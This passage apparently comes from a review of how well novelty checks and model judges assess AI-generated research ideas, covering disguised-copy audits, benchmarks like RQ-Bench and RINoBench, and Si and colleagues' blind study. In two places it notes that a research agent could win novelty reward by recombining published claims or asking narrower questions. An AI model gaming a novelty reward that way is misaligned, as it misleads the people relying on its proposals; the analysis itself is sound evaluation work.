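The two models were almost equally good at recognising a source they were given. They did much worse when they had to search for it, with up to five rounds of queries and 50 papers. GPT-4o scored higher without any papers, probably because it wrote the copies.

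The earlier formula, in which the chance of a catch is the chance $r$ of finding the source times the chance $c$ of recognising it, gives a rough estimate of how often the search succeeded:

$$r_{\text{Claude}} = \frac{0.513}{0.888} \approx 0.58, \qquad r_{\text{GPT-4o}} = \frac{0.685}{0.890} \approx 0.77$$

This assumes that a model recognises a source equally well whether it receives the source alone or among other search results, and that it never reports copying because of the wrong paper. The search found more sources than estimated if the other results make the model less likely to recognise the source, and fewer if the model sometimes reports copying because of the wrong paper.

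At these retrieval rates, a judge like CoI-Agent's would catch only about 56% to 75% of disguised proposals, compared with the 97% that CoI-Agent's judge caught when the source was in the pool. This estimate combines different models and papers, and newer search methods may do better. Still, the audit's catch rates are probably higher than a check that searches a real database would achieve.

Shahid and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on retrieval. Their Idea Novelty Checker correctly labelled about 90% of 58 ideas that were not novel. When they replaced its final ranking by facets with a ranking by general relevance, accuracy fell to 14%, even though about eight of the ten selected papers stayed the same. With keyword search alone, accuracy was 5%. A few papers can evidently determine the verdict, but such a large drop from changing about two papers in ten is surprising and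 needs replication.

Both experiments used only old ideas, so neither measured false alarms. A program that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%. The results show how often each method misses old work, but not whether it would leave the hospital any new ideas to test.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, on 36 of the copied proposals. Neither identified any of them. With so few proposals, the true detection rates could be as high as 8%. Turnitin's failure is not surprising, since it mainly matches text and the ideas had been reworded.

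### One filter, two very different rejection rates

According to Gupta and Pruthi, the filter of Si and colleagues removes only about 1% of proposals in its own pipeline. In the audit, the same filter rejected 96% of the later-published ideas. A single match is enough for rejection, but extra comparisons can't explain the difference, because the audit's version compared each idea with only five papers, while the original makes ten comparisons per proposal. If the comparisons were independent, these rejection rates would imply a match in about one in 1,000 comparisons in the original pipeline and in nearly half of those in the audit.

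The judge model is one possible cause. The pipeline used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the audit used Sonnet 4.6. Shahid and colleagues gave two models the filter's instructions and the same ten papers per idea. GPT-4o agreed with expert labels 78% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56% of the time. In the audit, when models judged the later-published ideas using the eight nearest abstracts, GPT-OSS 120B rejected 6%, Sonnet 4.6 rejected 12% and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 26%. Even with the same model and prompt, running Sonnet 4.6 on another cloud service raised the false alarms from 13 to 27 among 150 ideas.

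The audit also changed which papers were available for comparison. The original pipeline searched a vast database by keyword. Liu and colleagues instead supplied a pool drawn from one paper's references and the papers that cite it, and selected the nearest ones by embedding. These papers were all likely to concern nearly the same problem, so a judge that treats "related" as "the same" would reject far more often.

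The audit also shortened the proposals from one or two pages to descriptions of 150 to 400 words. A short description leaves out details that might distinguish an idea from earlier work.

The most likely explanation is that the audit used a stricter judge, shorter proposals and more closely related papers. Nobody has run the old judge on the audit's pools or the new judge on the original proposals, so we don't know how much each change contributed. The original 1% may also be wrong. In a separate study, described in a later section, experts found copied work among proposals that had passed the filter.

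This means that a filter's published error rates may no longer apply for the hospital after the judge model or database changes. The hospital could keep a set of proposals known to be old or new and run the filter on them after each change.

### Proposals made wholly of known parts

The audit's four sets include no proposal made entirely of known parts from several papers. Each disguised proposal comes from one paper, and each mixed proposal adds one known contribution to an idea that is supposed to be new.

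The nearest test is in the benchmark by Liu and Zhai, which checks whether a novelty score moves in the right direction when the comparison papers change. It uses 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research, with pools of roughly 1,200 to 1,900 papers. The test needs no human labels for novelty, but it counts any movement in the right direction as a success, however small, so a score can pass and still be far too high.

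In the full version of the scattered-claims test, all of a paper's claims (about seven) have a precedent in the pool, but no single earlier paper contains them all. The average scores barely changed:

| Score | Before | With every claim in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper | 0.230 | 0.206 |
| Relative Neighbor Density | 70.2 | 67.4 |
| NovaScore | 0.642 | 0.593 |

All three scores kept about 90% or more of their original value. An agent that assembled a proposal from seven published claims would therefore lose little novelty reward, whichever score was used.

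OpenNovelty, a system that searches for precedents for each contribution separately, did better. It traced the scattered claims to the altered papers in 76% to 78% of cases and gave no such verdict for 99 unaltered pools. Liu and Zhai tested it on only 100 papers because it uses about half a million tokens per paper. The added claims were plain sentences in abstracts, so they were probably easier to find than claims deep inside a real paper.

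The tournament of Si and colleagues did not respond specifically to prior work. In one area, adding a copy of a paper to the tournament lowered the paper's rank 71% of the time, while adding an unrelated paper lowered it 73% of the time.

No score in the benchmark handled later literature well either. A paper's novelty score should be lower against papers published after it than against the newest earlier papers, because later papers are more likely to contain its ideas. The nearest-paper score was lower for only 42% of papers and the score from The AI Scientist's judge for only 40%, both below the 50% expected by chance. Liu and Zhai suggest that the scores respond to when the papers were written rather than to their content. If so, an old idea in current vocabulary may look new because the language of its field has changed.

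ClaimNov should in principle detect when all the parts of a proposal are known, but its final question would probably still lead it to accept the proposal as novel. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes to use paper A's cloud-removal method for paper B's pneumonia task. If each claim has one match rated 5 and the rest are rated 2, the novelty score is about 0.37, lower than the disguised copy's 0.52. But the final model checks for a single paper with both the same problem and the same approach, and neither A nor B has both.

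Passing the proposal may even be right if there is a good reason for the combination. Liu and Zhai's test can't settle this, because the claims it scatters come from real papers that combined them for a reason. A direct test would need proposals assembled from the claims of several papers. Experts would have to label which combinations have a good reason behind them, and a good check would pass those and reject the rest.

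## Model judges compared with experts and with later research

Unlike disguised proposals, most ideas from a research agent have no known correct novelty rating. To test a novelty judge on these ideas, researchers compare its ratings with expert judgments or with what the field later published and cited.

Experts know only part of the literature, they often disagree, and their ratings can mix novelty with quality, as the ICLR reviewers' ratings did. Later papers don't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea, but they show whether other people pursued it, not whether it was new. If the hospital's agent proposed an original method that nobody tried for ten years, a comparison with the next two years of papers would count the proposal as a failure. The obvious next step after a popular paper would count as a success, because several groups would probably publish it within months. A perfect judge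 of novelty could therefore score badly when tested against later papers.

### Experts and judges on the same questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares model judges with experts on research questions instead of full proposals. A research question says what to find out without committing to a method, so nobody has to weigh the method's feasibility as well. The paper's benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 computer-science papers that appeared between January 2025 and April 2026. Each paper is in the most cited tenth of its subfield.

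Models reconstructed the questions from the papers. One model picked out the earlier works that most influenced each paper, and another identified the gaps in those works that the paper addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then wrote the questions from those gaps and the paper's contributions. Human checkers compared 50 of the questions with their papers and accepted them all.

Six language models then read the same earlier works, and each wrote five questions of its own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap. They scored each question once alone and once in a set containing the authors' question and one model's five. The analysis compared the authors' question with the model's highest-scoring one.

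Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately. The figure rose to 49.1% when they compared the same questions side by side.

Taking the best of five strongly favours the model. If all six questions were equally good and the scores differed only by random error, with no ties, one of the model's five would come first in 5/6 of cases, or 83%. So these win rates alone don't show that the judges overrate model questions.

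The comparison with experts is more informative. Experts in language processing and machine learning read 50 pairs of questions, each containing the authors' question and GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which. They rated only non-obviousness, on the same scale as the model judges.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
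| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

A dislike of machine-written prose can't explain the experts' choices, because a model wrote both questions in every pair.

The two experts gave the same answer for 60% of pairs. Given how often each of them chose each answer, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.2. Both generally preferred the authors' questions, but they agreed much less about which ones to prefer. The first expert's preference, 39 pairs to 7, is too strong to be luck, but the second expert's, 28 to 19, could be. The study is small compared with the survey of 6,749 scientists described in the next section.

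The authors' questions also had the advantage of hindsight, since Gemini wrote them with the finished paper in view. Before doing any research, the hospital might ask why its software fails on pictures from portable machines. Afterwards, it might ask whether the software relies on the text labels that those machines print in the corner. The later question sounds less obvious because it contains part of the answer. The experts may have been rewarding this hindsight, which would make the comparison unfair to GPT-5.5. Hindsight doesn't explain why the model judges tended to prefer GPT-5.5's questions on the same pairs. Best-of-five selection may explain some of that preference, because errors in the judges' scores probably helped the selected questions win.

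### Narrow questions and distance

The experts said that many of the model's questions were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the judges rate "source-boundedness", or how closely a question keeps to a single paper, dataset, metric or experiment. The scale again runs from 0 to 3, with lower scores for broader questions. Even when the analysis used only the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions, the average was 1.17, compared with 0.47 for the authors' questions.

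The authors' questions were closer to the background papers in embedding space than any of the six models' questions were, although one might expect a narrow question to lie close to the background. This held for both embedding models, whether there was one background paper or several. With a single background paper, the average cosine similarity was 0.612 for the authors' questions and 0.590 for GPT-5.5's on one embedding model, and 0.538 and 0.458 on the other.

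A distance-based novelty score would therefore tend to rank the models' questions above the authors', the opposite of the experts' ranking. With distance measured as one minus similarity, GPT-5.5's questions score 0.410 and the authors' 0.388 on the first embedding model, and 0.542 and 0.462 on the second. This is possibly because a narrow question names details that a summary of the paper's contributions leaves out. For example, "Does the 2024 model's calibration error rise on portable X-rays of patients over 80?" shares less with such a summary than "How can a model stay accurate when the X-ray machine changes?" The comparison covers only the background papers, so distance from the whole literature could behave differently. But it suggests that raising a distance score won't make an agent's questions broader.

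Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that experts' views on non-obviousness correlate strongly with narrowness, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The judges' verdicts on narrowness (which question was less source-bound) matched the first expert's choices on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of pairs, but the second expert's in only 46% and 50%. Always picking the authors' question would have matched the first expert in 78% of pairs and the second in 56%, so the verdicts didn't help predict the experts' choices in particular pairs.

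The researchers also removed the restrictive instructions from the prompt that Gemini 3.1 Pro used to write questions. Gemini rated the new questions' source-boundedness at 0.47, down from 1.00 and equal to the authors' score. But its ratings for originality also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90, and those for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46. In 50 new pairs, one expert still preferred the authors' question 62% of the time and the other 56%.

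The lower originality ratings may be literally correct, since broader questions are more likely to have precedents. But if the hospital's agent were trained on these ratings, it could get a higher reward by asking narrower questions, which is what the experts had complained about.

### Reviewers' scores on 1,381 ideas

*Is this Idea Novel?* uses many more expert judgments, taken from reviews of ICLR submissions in 2022 and 2023. Its benchmark, RINoBench, includes only papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point across both novelty scales. Each paper's average score is converted to a rating from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). A model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. After further quality checks, 1,381 ideas remained, with an average of 25 related papers each.

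Seven models rated the 277 ideas in the test set and gave reasons. The benchmark reports F1 scores instead of plain accuracy. For one rating, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's uses of that rating that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of ideas deserving the rating that receive it. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, with each rating counted equally however rare it is. The table also gives the average error in points and the similarity between the model's reasons and the reviewers', on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows are calculated from the number of test ideas at each rating.

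| Judge | Macro F1 | Average error | Similarity of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.6 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.0 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5 | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| Always answering 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 | – |
| Guessing at random | about 18.5 | 1.44 | – |

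The models' ratings were off by about one point on average, and a program that rated every idea 3 would have a smaller error than any of them. Random guessing would get a higher macro F1 than GPT-5, though with much larger errors. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, which greatly lowers their macro F1 because rare ratings count as much as common ones. This is a serious weakness for the hospital, which needs to find a few exceptional proposals among 300.

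The models' reasons were much better than their ratings. The reasons covered 86% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 75% to 86% of the reviewers' points about what was new. At most about 4% of a model's points in either category lacked support in the material it had read. A model judge can apparently list the right similarities and differences but fail to weigh them as a reviewer would.

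Some of this similarity comes from how the benchmark works. The models gave many more reasons than the reviewers, and a longer list is more likely to include any given point. A model also produced the reviewers' reasons by summarizing their comments. The benchmark dropped ideas whose summary relied on anything outside the supplied material, which removed cases where a reviewer had used wider knowledge.

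The reviewers' ratings are an imperfect reference for the models' ratings. The reviewers read the whole paper and scored "novelty and significance" together, whereas the models read a summary and rated novelty alone. A model that correctly rates a new but unimportant idea as novel could therefore disagree with a low score from the reviewers. None of the seven models is newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so current models may do better.

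### Later papers as the yardstick

*HindSight* measures ideas against papers that appeared after a cutoff date, which was June 2023 in its experiment. Llama 3.3 70B generated 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For 100 of the ideas, the model started from a published paper and could search the earlier literature; for the other 100, it had only the name of the topic. The program then compared every idea with 27,589 papers from the 30 months after the cutoff.

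A paper counts as a match if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the idea's and it is among the 20 nearest. Each paper $p$ has an impact score

$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

Here $\hat{c}(p)$ is the paper's citation count rescaled from 0 to 1, and $v(p)$ is 1 if a leading conference published the paper and 0 otherwise. The idea gets the highest impact score among its matches, or 0 if it has no matches.

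The ideas written with retrieval had a median score of 0.403. Of this, 0.4 almost certainly comes from the conference term, because a few very highly cited papers push the rescaled citation counts of most others close to 0. For a typical idea, the score therefore mainly reflects whether similar work later appeared at a leading conference.

A separate model, Qwen3-32B, rated each idea three times without seeing the later papers. It gave nearly the same overall ratings to ideas written with retrieval (7.44) and without it (7.40), although 81% of the ideas written with retrieval matched later papers, compared with 42% of the others. It also rated the ideas written without retrieval as more novel, at 7.11 compared with 6.68.

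Among the ideas written with retrieval, the judge's novelty ratings had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the scores from later papers. The correlation was +0.25 for its feasibility ratings and −0.22 for its impact ratings. Among the ideas written without retrieval, the correlation for novelty was −0.14, which could easily be chance. Even −0.29 is weak, since the two rankings share only about 8% of their variance.

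*HindSight* interprets the negative correlation as a sign that judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. Some examples support this, such as a broad "game-theoretic framework" for aligning systems of several agents, which the judge rated 8 out of 10 but which matched no later papers. But a good novelty judge could produce the same correlation, because the test doesn't check whether an idea also matched papers from before the cutoff. An idea that was already well known in 2022 might match many follow-up papers and score highly, and a judge that gave it a low novelty rating would be right. The audit of novelty checks avoided this problem by also comparing its later-published ideas with earlier papers.

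Several other features limit the result:

- Llama 3.3's training data run to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have remembered some of the papers it seemed to anticipate. One of the showcased matches is IP-Adapter, an image-generation method that came out in August 2023.
- Embedding similarities between AI texts mostly fall between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93 nearly every idea had a match, and *HindSight* chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well.
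- The ideas written with retrieval started from specific papers, so they may resemble later abstracts because they read like abstracts.
- There was only one judge model.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) introduces a larger test of the same kind, with 624 episodes across 52 topics. In each episode, a system reads a field's literature up to a cutoff and proposes up to five ranked ideas, which the benchmark compares with later papers.

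How close a match must be makes a large difference, as *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) shows. The study measures how well models generate ideas, not how well they judge them. In a method similar to Twenty Questions, a model tries to reach the idea of a recent paper by asking multiple-choice questions, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which has a summary of the recent paper, picks the answers. An answer with probability $p$ counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits. Three answers with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 count as 2, 3 and 5 bits, or 10 in total.

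Without help, the first model would have picked those three answers at random with probability $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. So if a guided run takes $K$ bits of guidance to reach the target idea, the model's chance of reaching it unaided is at least $2^{-K}$. (If the matching test sometimes rejects the final idea, that adds to $K$.) The true chance may be much higher, because other sequences of answers could lead to the same idea.

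Wen and colleagues used 87 papers from May to September 2026, excluding any that the models could recall from the title. They set two standards for a match. The looser one requires the same research direction and type of contribution, and the stricter one also requires the same central object and defining mechanism. On the 74 papers where Claude Opus 5's ideas met the stricter standard, the average bit count was 56.8 under the looser standard and 72.2 under the stricter one. The extra 15.4 bits reduce the guaranteed probability by a factor of about 43,000.

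*HindSight* acknowledges that its embeddings capture similarity of topic, so its matches may not meet either of these standards. Predicting that people will work on a topic is probably much easier than predicting what they will do. Under a strict standard, though, most good ideas would fail to match any particular paper, so the lack of a match would be weak evidence about their quality. Wen and colleagues also point out that reaching an idea once in many attempts doesn't show that a model can predict which ideas will work, which is what the hospital needs when it chooses its five tests.

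### Prompts and self-preference

A judge's ratings also depend on the wording of the request. Shahid and colleagues used TextGrad, a program that rewrites a model's instructions to improve its results, to refine prompts for labelling ideas as novel or not novel. Two of the resulting prompts both included instructions to check for unique methods and compare the idea with existing work. The judge labelled 0% of the validation ideas correctly with one prompt and 60% with the other. There were only ten validation ideas, and 0% is so far below chance that the program may have failed to read the answers. Shahid and colleagues could not explain the difference. The increase from 27.2% to 49.1% in RQ-Bench is based on far more cases, and the judges there scored the same questions under the same criteria.

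A judge may also favour text from its own model. Wen and colleagues chose a judge that was not among their idea generators for this reason, and *HindSight* took its judge from a different model family. RQ-Bench offers a partial test, because both of its judges also wrote questions. Both rated GPT-5.5's questions above their own. For originality, Gemini rated its own questions 0.13 points above DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek rated Gemini's 0.05 points above its own. Gemini's lead was thus 0.08 points larger when Gemini was the judge. For non-obviousness, the difference was only about 0.01.

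Gemini's disagreement with the experts probably does not come from a preference for its own writing. Gemini also wrote the authors' questions from their papers, so a strong preference of that kind should have favoured those questions, but it chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of the blind pairs. These were single questions of about 25 words, and a judge might recognise its own model's style more easily in a long proposal.

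### Where model judges do better

Model judges agree better with experts when they receive relevant papers and a clear definition of novelty. Shahid and colleagues' Idea Novelty Checker gives the judge ten papers and 15 examples that experts have labelled and explained. The team tested it on 32 ideas that two experts had labelled using the same ten papers for each idea. The judges below are GPT-4o unless the table names another model, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

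| Instructions | Correct, of 32 | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 22 | – |
| Examples from conference reviews | 19 | – |
| Experts' examples, without their related papers | 24 | – |
| Experts' examples, with papers and reasons | 26 | 0.59 |
| Filter of Si and colleagues | 25 | 0.52 |
| Filter of Si and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 0.19 |
| Check from The AI Scientist | 15 | 0.05 |

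The kappa of 0.59 is a little below the 0.64 and 0.68 that the experts reached with each other. By this measure, a model judge is almost as reliable as a second expert and costs far less.

Shahid and colleagues report about 13% higher agreement for the checker than for the filter of Si and colleagues, but the difference is one idea out of 32. With so few ideas, the checker's true accuracy could be from about 65% to 91%. The same two people labelled both the examples and the test ideas, and one system generated most of those ideas, so the checker may have learned these experts' particular view of novelty. The comparison didn't test the search because the papers were supplied.

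Even so, the result fits with the tests on disguised proposals, in which models recognised a supplied source about 89% of the time. A judge can tell from the text whether an idea differs from ten given papers in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, but judging non-obviousness requires a sense of what people in the field would have expected. RQ-Bench shows a similar contrast, as its two judges agreed on source-boundedness in 86% of the first 50 pairs but on non-obviousness in only 52%.

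Experts are also an imperfect standard. Two of them agreed only slightly more than chance on which RQ-Bench questions were less obvious, so no judge could have matched both closely. A model can learn part of what the field will value, as Scientific Judge did with citations. The hospital could reasonably have a judge find the papers closest to each proposal and list the differences, then have a radiologist decide whether those differences matter.

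## Blind ratings of model-written and human-written ideas

The hospital could compare its agent with its staff by mixing proposals from both and having radiologists rate them without knowing who wrote which. Si and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2024 on ideas about prompting, using the agent described earlier. That agent ran on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now over two years old, so the results may not hold for current models.

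### The design

Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them; 24 did both, but none reviewed their own idea. Most were PhD students, and all were required to have a paper at a major AI conference. Each writer had ten days to write one idea and received $300 for it. The five best-rated ideas earned another $1,000. The writers spent an average of five and a half hours and promised not to use AI tools. The team removed one of the 50 ideas it received because it paraphrased the abstract of an existing paper.

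Each writer chose one of the seven topics, and the agent supplied an idea on the same topic, so both groups had the same mix of topics. The writers and the agent worked from the same instructions, example and template, which asks for a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The agent's proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human proposals' 902, and reviewers may have taken the extra detail as a sign of quality.

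The study compared three sets of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the agent's own top-ranked ideas, and ideas that the first author picked by hand from the agent's output. The last set was meant to show how good the agent's ideas could be with a better ranker. Two to four people reviewed each idea, for a total of 298 reviews that took about half an hour each. Reviewers scored five qualities from 1 to 10.

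| Quality | Human ideas | Agent's ideas, ranked by the agent | Agent's ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, a 5 means an idea differs from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 means it probably differs enough. Human ideas averaged just below 5, and agent ideas averaged between 5 and 6.

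### How strong the findings are

Reviews of the same idea are not independent evidence, and some reviewers are more generous than others, so Si and colleagues tested the differences in three ways. The first test treated each review as a separate data point, the second used each idea's average score, and the third compared each reviewer's average scores for human and agent ideas. The table shows the p-values for comparing the human ideas with those the agent ranked highest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Because the study made several comparisons, these values are corrected upwards, to a maximum of 1.

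| Quality | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | under 0.01 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Excitement | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Feasibility | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The novelty finding holds in all three tests. When scores are averaged by idea, the agent's ideas score 0.76 points higher than the human ideas, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen agent idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human idea about two times in three.

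The feasibility finding is much weaker than people often suggest. Si and colleagues write in their abstract that reviewers judged the AI ideas "slightly weaker on feasibility". The AI ideas did score 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on average, depending on the analysis, but the difference was not significant in any test. A fourth analysis, which modelled reviewers, ideas and topics together, estimated the difference at 0.30 points (p = 0.31), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 points less feasible than the human ideas to 0.3 points more feasible.

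This doesn't show that the two groups are equally feasible either. With so few ideas, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 points, and Si and colleagues say the study was too small to settle the question. The agent's ideas weren't infeasible in absolute terms, because a 6 on the scale means that a typical PhD student could carry out the project in one or two months with reasonable planning.

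The ratings also don't show much of a trade-off between novelty and feasibility across individual ideas. The correlation between the two scores was −0.07, compared with the −0.3 assumed in the earlier illustrative model of selection. Noise in the ratings pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true value could be more strongly negative, but this study provides little evidence of that. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A hospital that chose its five tests by such overall scores would barely take feasibility into account.

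### What the reviewers objected to

In their written comments, reviewers explained what could make an agent's idea hard to carry out. Most often, the proposal was vague about implementation. One reviewer asked how to compute a "weighted sum" that a proposal mentioned without defining. Other proposals used datasets that didn't fit the question, or assumed that a model can reliably flag its own false statements. Some needed too many resources, even though the agent was instructed to consider feasibility. One involved further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, although the review form specified limited computing hardware.

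One of the agent's ideas, "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", is an impressive proposal with such a gap. It aims to help models with languages that have little training text by adding material in related languages to the prompt. In its worked example, the model must translate a Sicilian proverb meaning "where there's smoke, there's fire", and the prompt supplies the same proverb in Italian, Neapolitan and Latin. Three reviewers gave the idea 9, 8 and 8 for novelty, an average equal to the highest in the study.

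The reviewers scored the idea's feasibility 8, 5 and 8. The one who gave the 5 expected that choosing the related languages and designing the prompts would take substantial effort. Another asked how the researchers would obtain the prompts in the other languages. This is a serious question because the plan doesn't explain how to write the Italian version of a sentence without first understanding the Sicilian one. The idea's average feasibility score was 7, above the average for human ideas. A score given after half an hour's reading can apparently fail to reflect a problem that researchers would meet early in the project.

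Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing research and practical constraints, but often incremental. Many of the ideas applied a known technique to a new problem or added one step to an existing method. One reviewer thought a proposal would probably work but wouldn't be groundbreaking. The writers may have aimed for projects they could finish, which would lower their novelty scores without showing that they were less able to think of new ideas.

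### Objections and replies

The human writers may not have offered their best ideas. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. Si and colleagues accept this, and planned to compare papers accepted at a leading conference with ideas the agent had generated before those papers came out. The 2024 result therefore shows that the agent's ideas were rated above ordinary ideas that researchers, mostly students, produced in an afternoon or so, but not that the agent can outdo the ideas they would choose to spend a year on.

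Reviewers also disagreed with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 66.0% in an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for ICLR submissions, where reviewers could read finished papers. Si and colleagues say that judging an idea without results is inherently more subjective, and they proposed having researchers carry out the ideas, as a later section describes.

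Random disagreement between reviewers can't explain the novelty result, because the tests already account for the wider error margins it causes. Disagreement matters more when choosing individual ideas. Consistent differences between reviewers accounted for about twice as much variance in the novelty scores as differences between ideas of the same kind. The hospital could learn something from the average rating of 49 proposals, but it would learn little about a single proposal from three radiologists' ratings.

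Errors that reviewers share, such as missing the same earlier papers, are more troubling. The form encouraged reviewers to search for related work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel. But nobody can search a whole literature in half an hour. Three people reviewed a human-written proposal to split a question into parts and look up documents for each part. One found a nearly identical paper and gave the proposal a 1 for novelty. Another gave it a 6, provided nobody had already combined the two techniques, and the third gave it a 5.

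If finding the source typically lowers a score from 6 to 1, the agent's lead would vanish if reviewers had missed a source for 15% more of the agent's ideas than of the human ones. That could happen if the agent's ideas were harder to trace. The style rewriting kept every method's name, so any obscure framing in coinages such as "Semantic Resonance" would have survived it. Si and colleagues acknowledge that even experts find novelty difficult to judge. (The next section describes an expert search that found copied work among their published examples.)

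Finally, the study used 49 ideas selected from the 28,000 short ones that the agent wrote across the seven topics, while each person submitted only one idea. Si and colleagues regard this selection as part of the method.

The ranker that selected the agent's ideas was poor. In a test on the study's ideas, it agreed with the reviewers about which were in the top half of the test set only 53.3% of the time. Even the first author's hand-picking raised average novelty by just 0.17 points, though it raised the overall score by 0.49. So picking the best ideas probably explains little of the novelty lead. Removing duplicates may explain more. If the agent writes one obvious idea 500 times and an unusual one once, each enters the tournament once, so the pool is far more unusual than the agent's ordinary output.

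This selection is fair for the hospital, which only needs the agent's final list to be good. But it means the study can't support the broader claim that language models are more original than researchers.

### A survey of 6,749 scientists

A much larger set of expert ratings comes from outside computer science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints (68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry). They used a model to extract each paper's research puzzle, background and hypotheses. They discarded a puzzle or background if any sentence came too close to the authors' answer, and gave the rest to 26 models, including five reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and two agents that search the web.

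For example, one puzzle is why loans to groups of poor borrowers, who are all liable if one defaults, are repaid at higher rates than loans to individuals. The authors' hypothesis was that group members monitor and pressure one another. The models had to propose their own hypotheses from only the puzzle and background.

Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 authors to each rate five model-written hypotheses about the puzzle their own paper addressed. The five were chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. Scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings, each covering one hypothesis. Those who took part resembled those who didn't in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI, but they may have differed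 in their attitude to AI.

The team then estimated how these ratings relate to one another, comparing each scientist's ratings only with the same scientist's average:

$$\Delta\text{adoption} \approx 0.31\,\Delta\text{probability} + 0.13\,\Delta\text{feasibility} + 0.12\,\Delta\text{novelty} + 1.28\,\Delta\text{similarity}$$

Here similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's hypothesis and the scientist's own. One point of probability mattered about as much as two and a half points of novelty. If a radiologist finds one proposal two points more novel than another but one point less likely to be true, the formula predicts a slight preference for the more probable one (0.24 − 0.31 = −0.07). Probability mattered somewhat more in biology and medicine than in social science, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments.

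Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. When similarity rose by 0.1, ratings were about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. Willingness to adopt an idea rose by 0.13 points beyond what those three ratings explain. Vanity may partly explain the preference, but the scientists had already studied the puzzle, so ideas like theirs may also have been more likely to be right.

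Scientists rated the models' hypotheses lowest for novelty, feasibility and probability in social science. Medical scientists were the most willing to adopt the ideas and social scientists the least. Senior social scientists accounted for most of that gap. Seniority affected willingness to adopt the ideas but not ratings of their quality.

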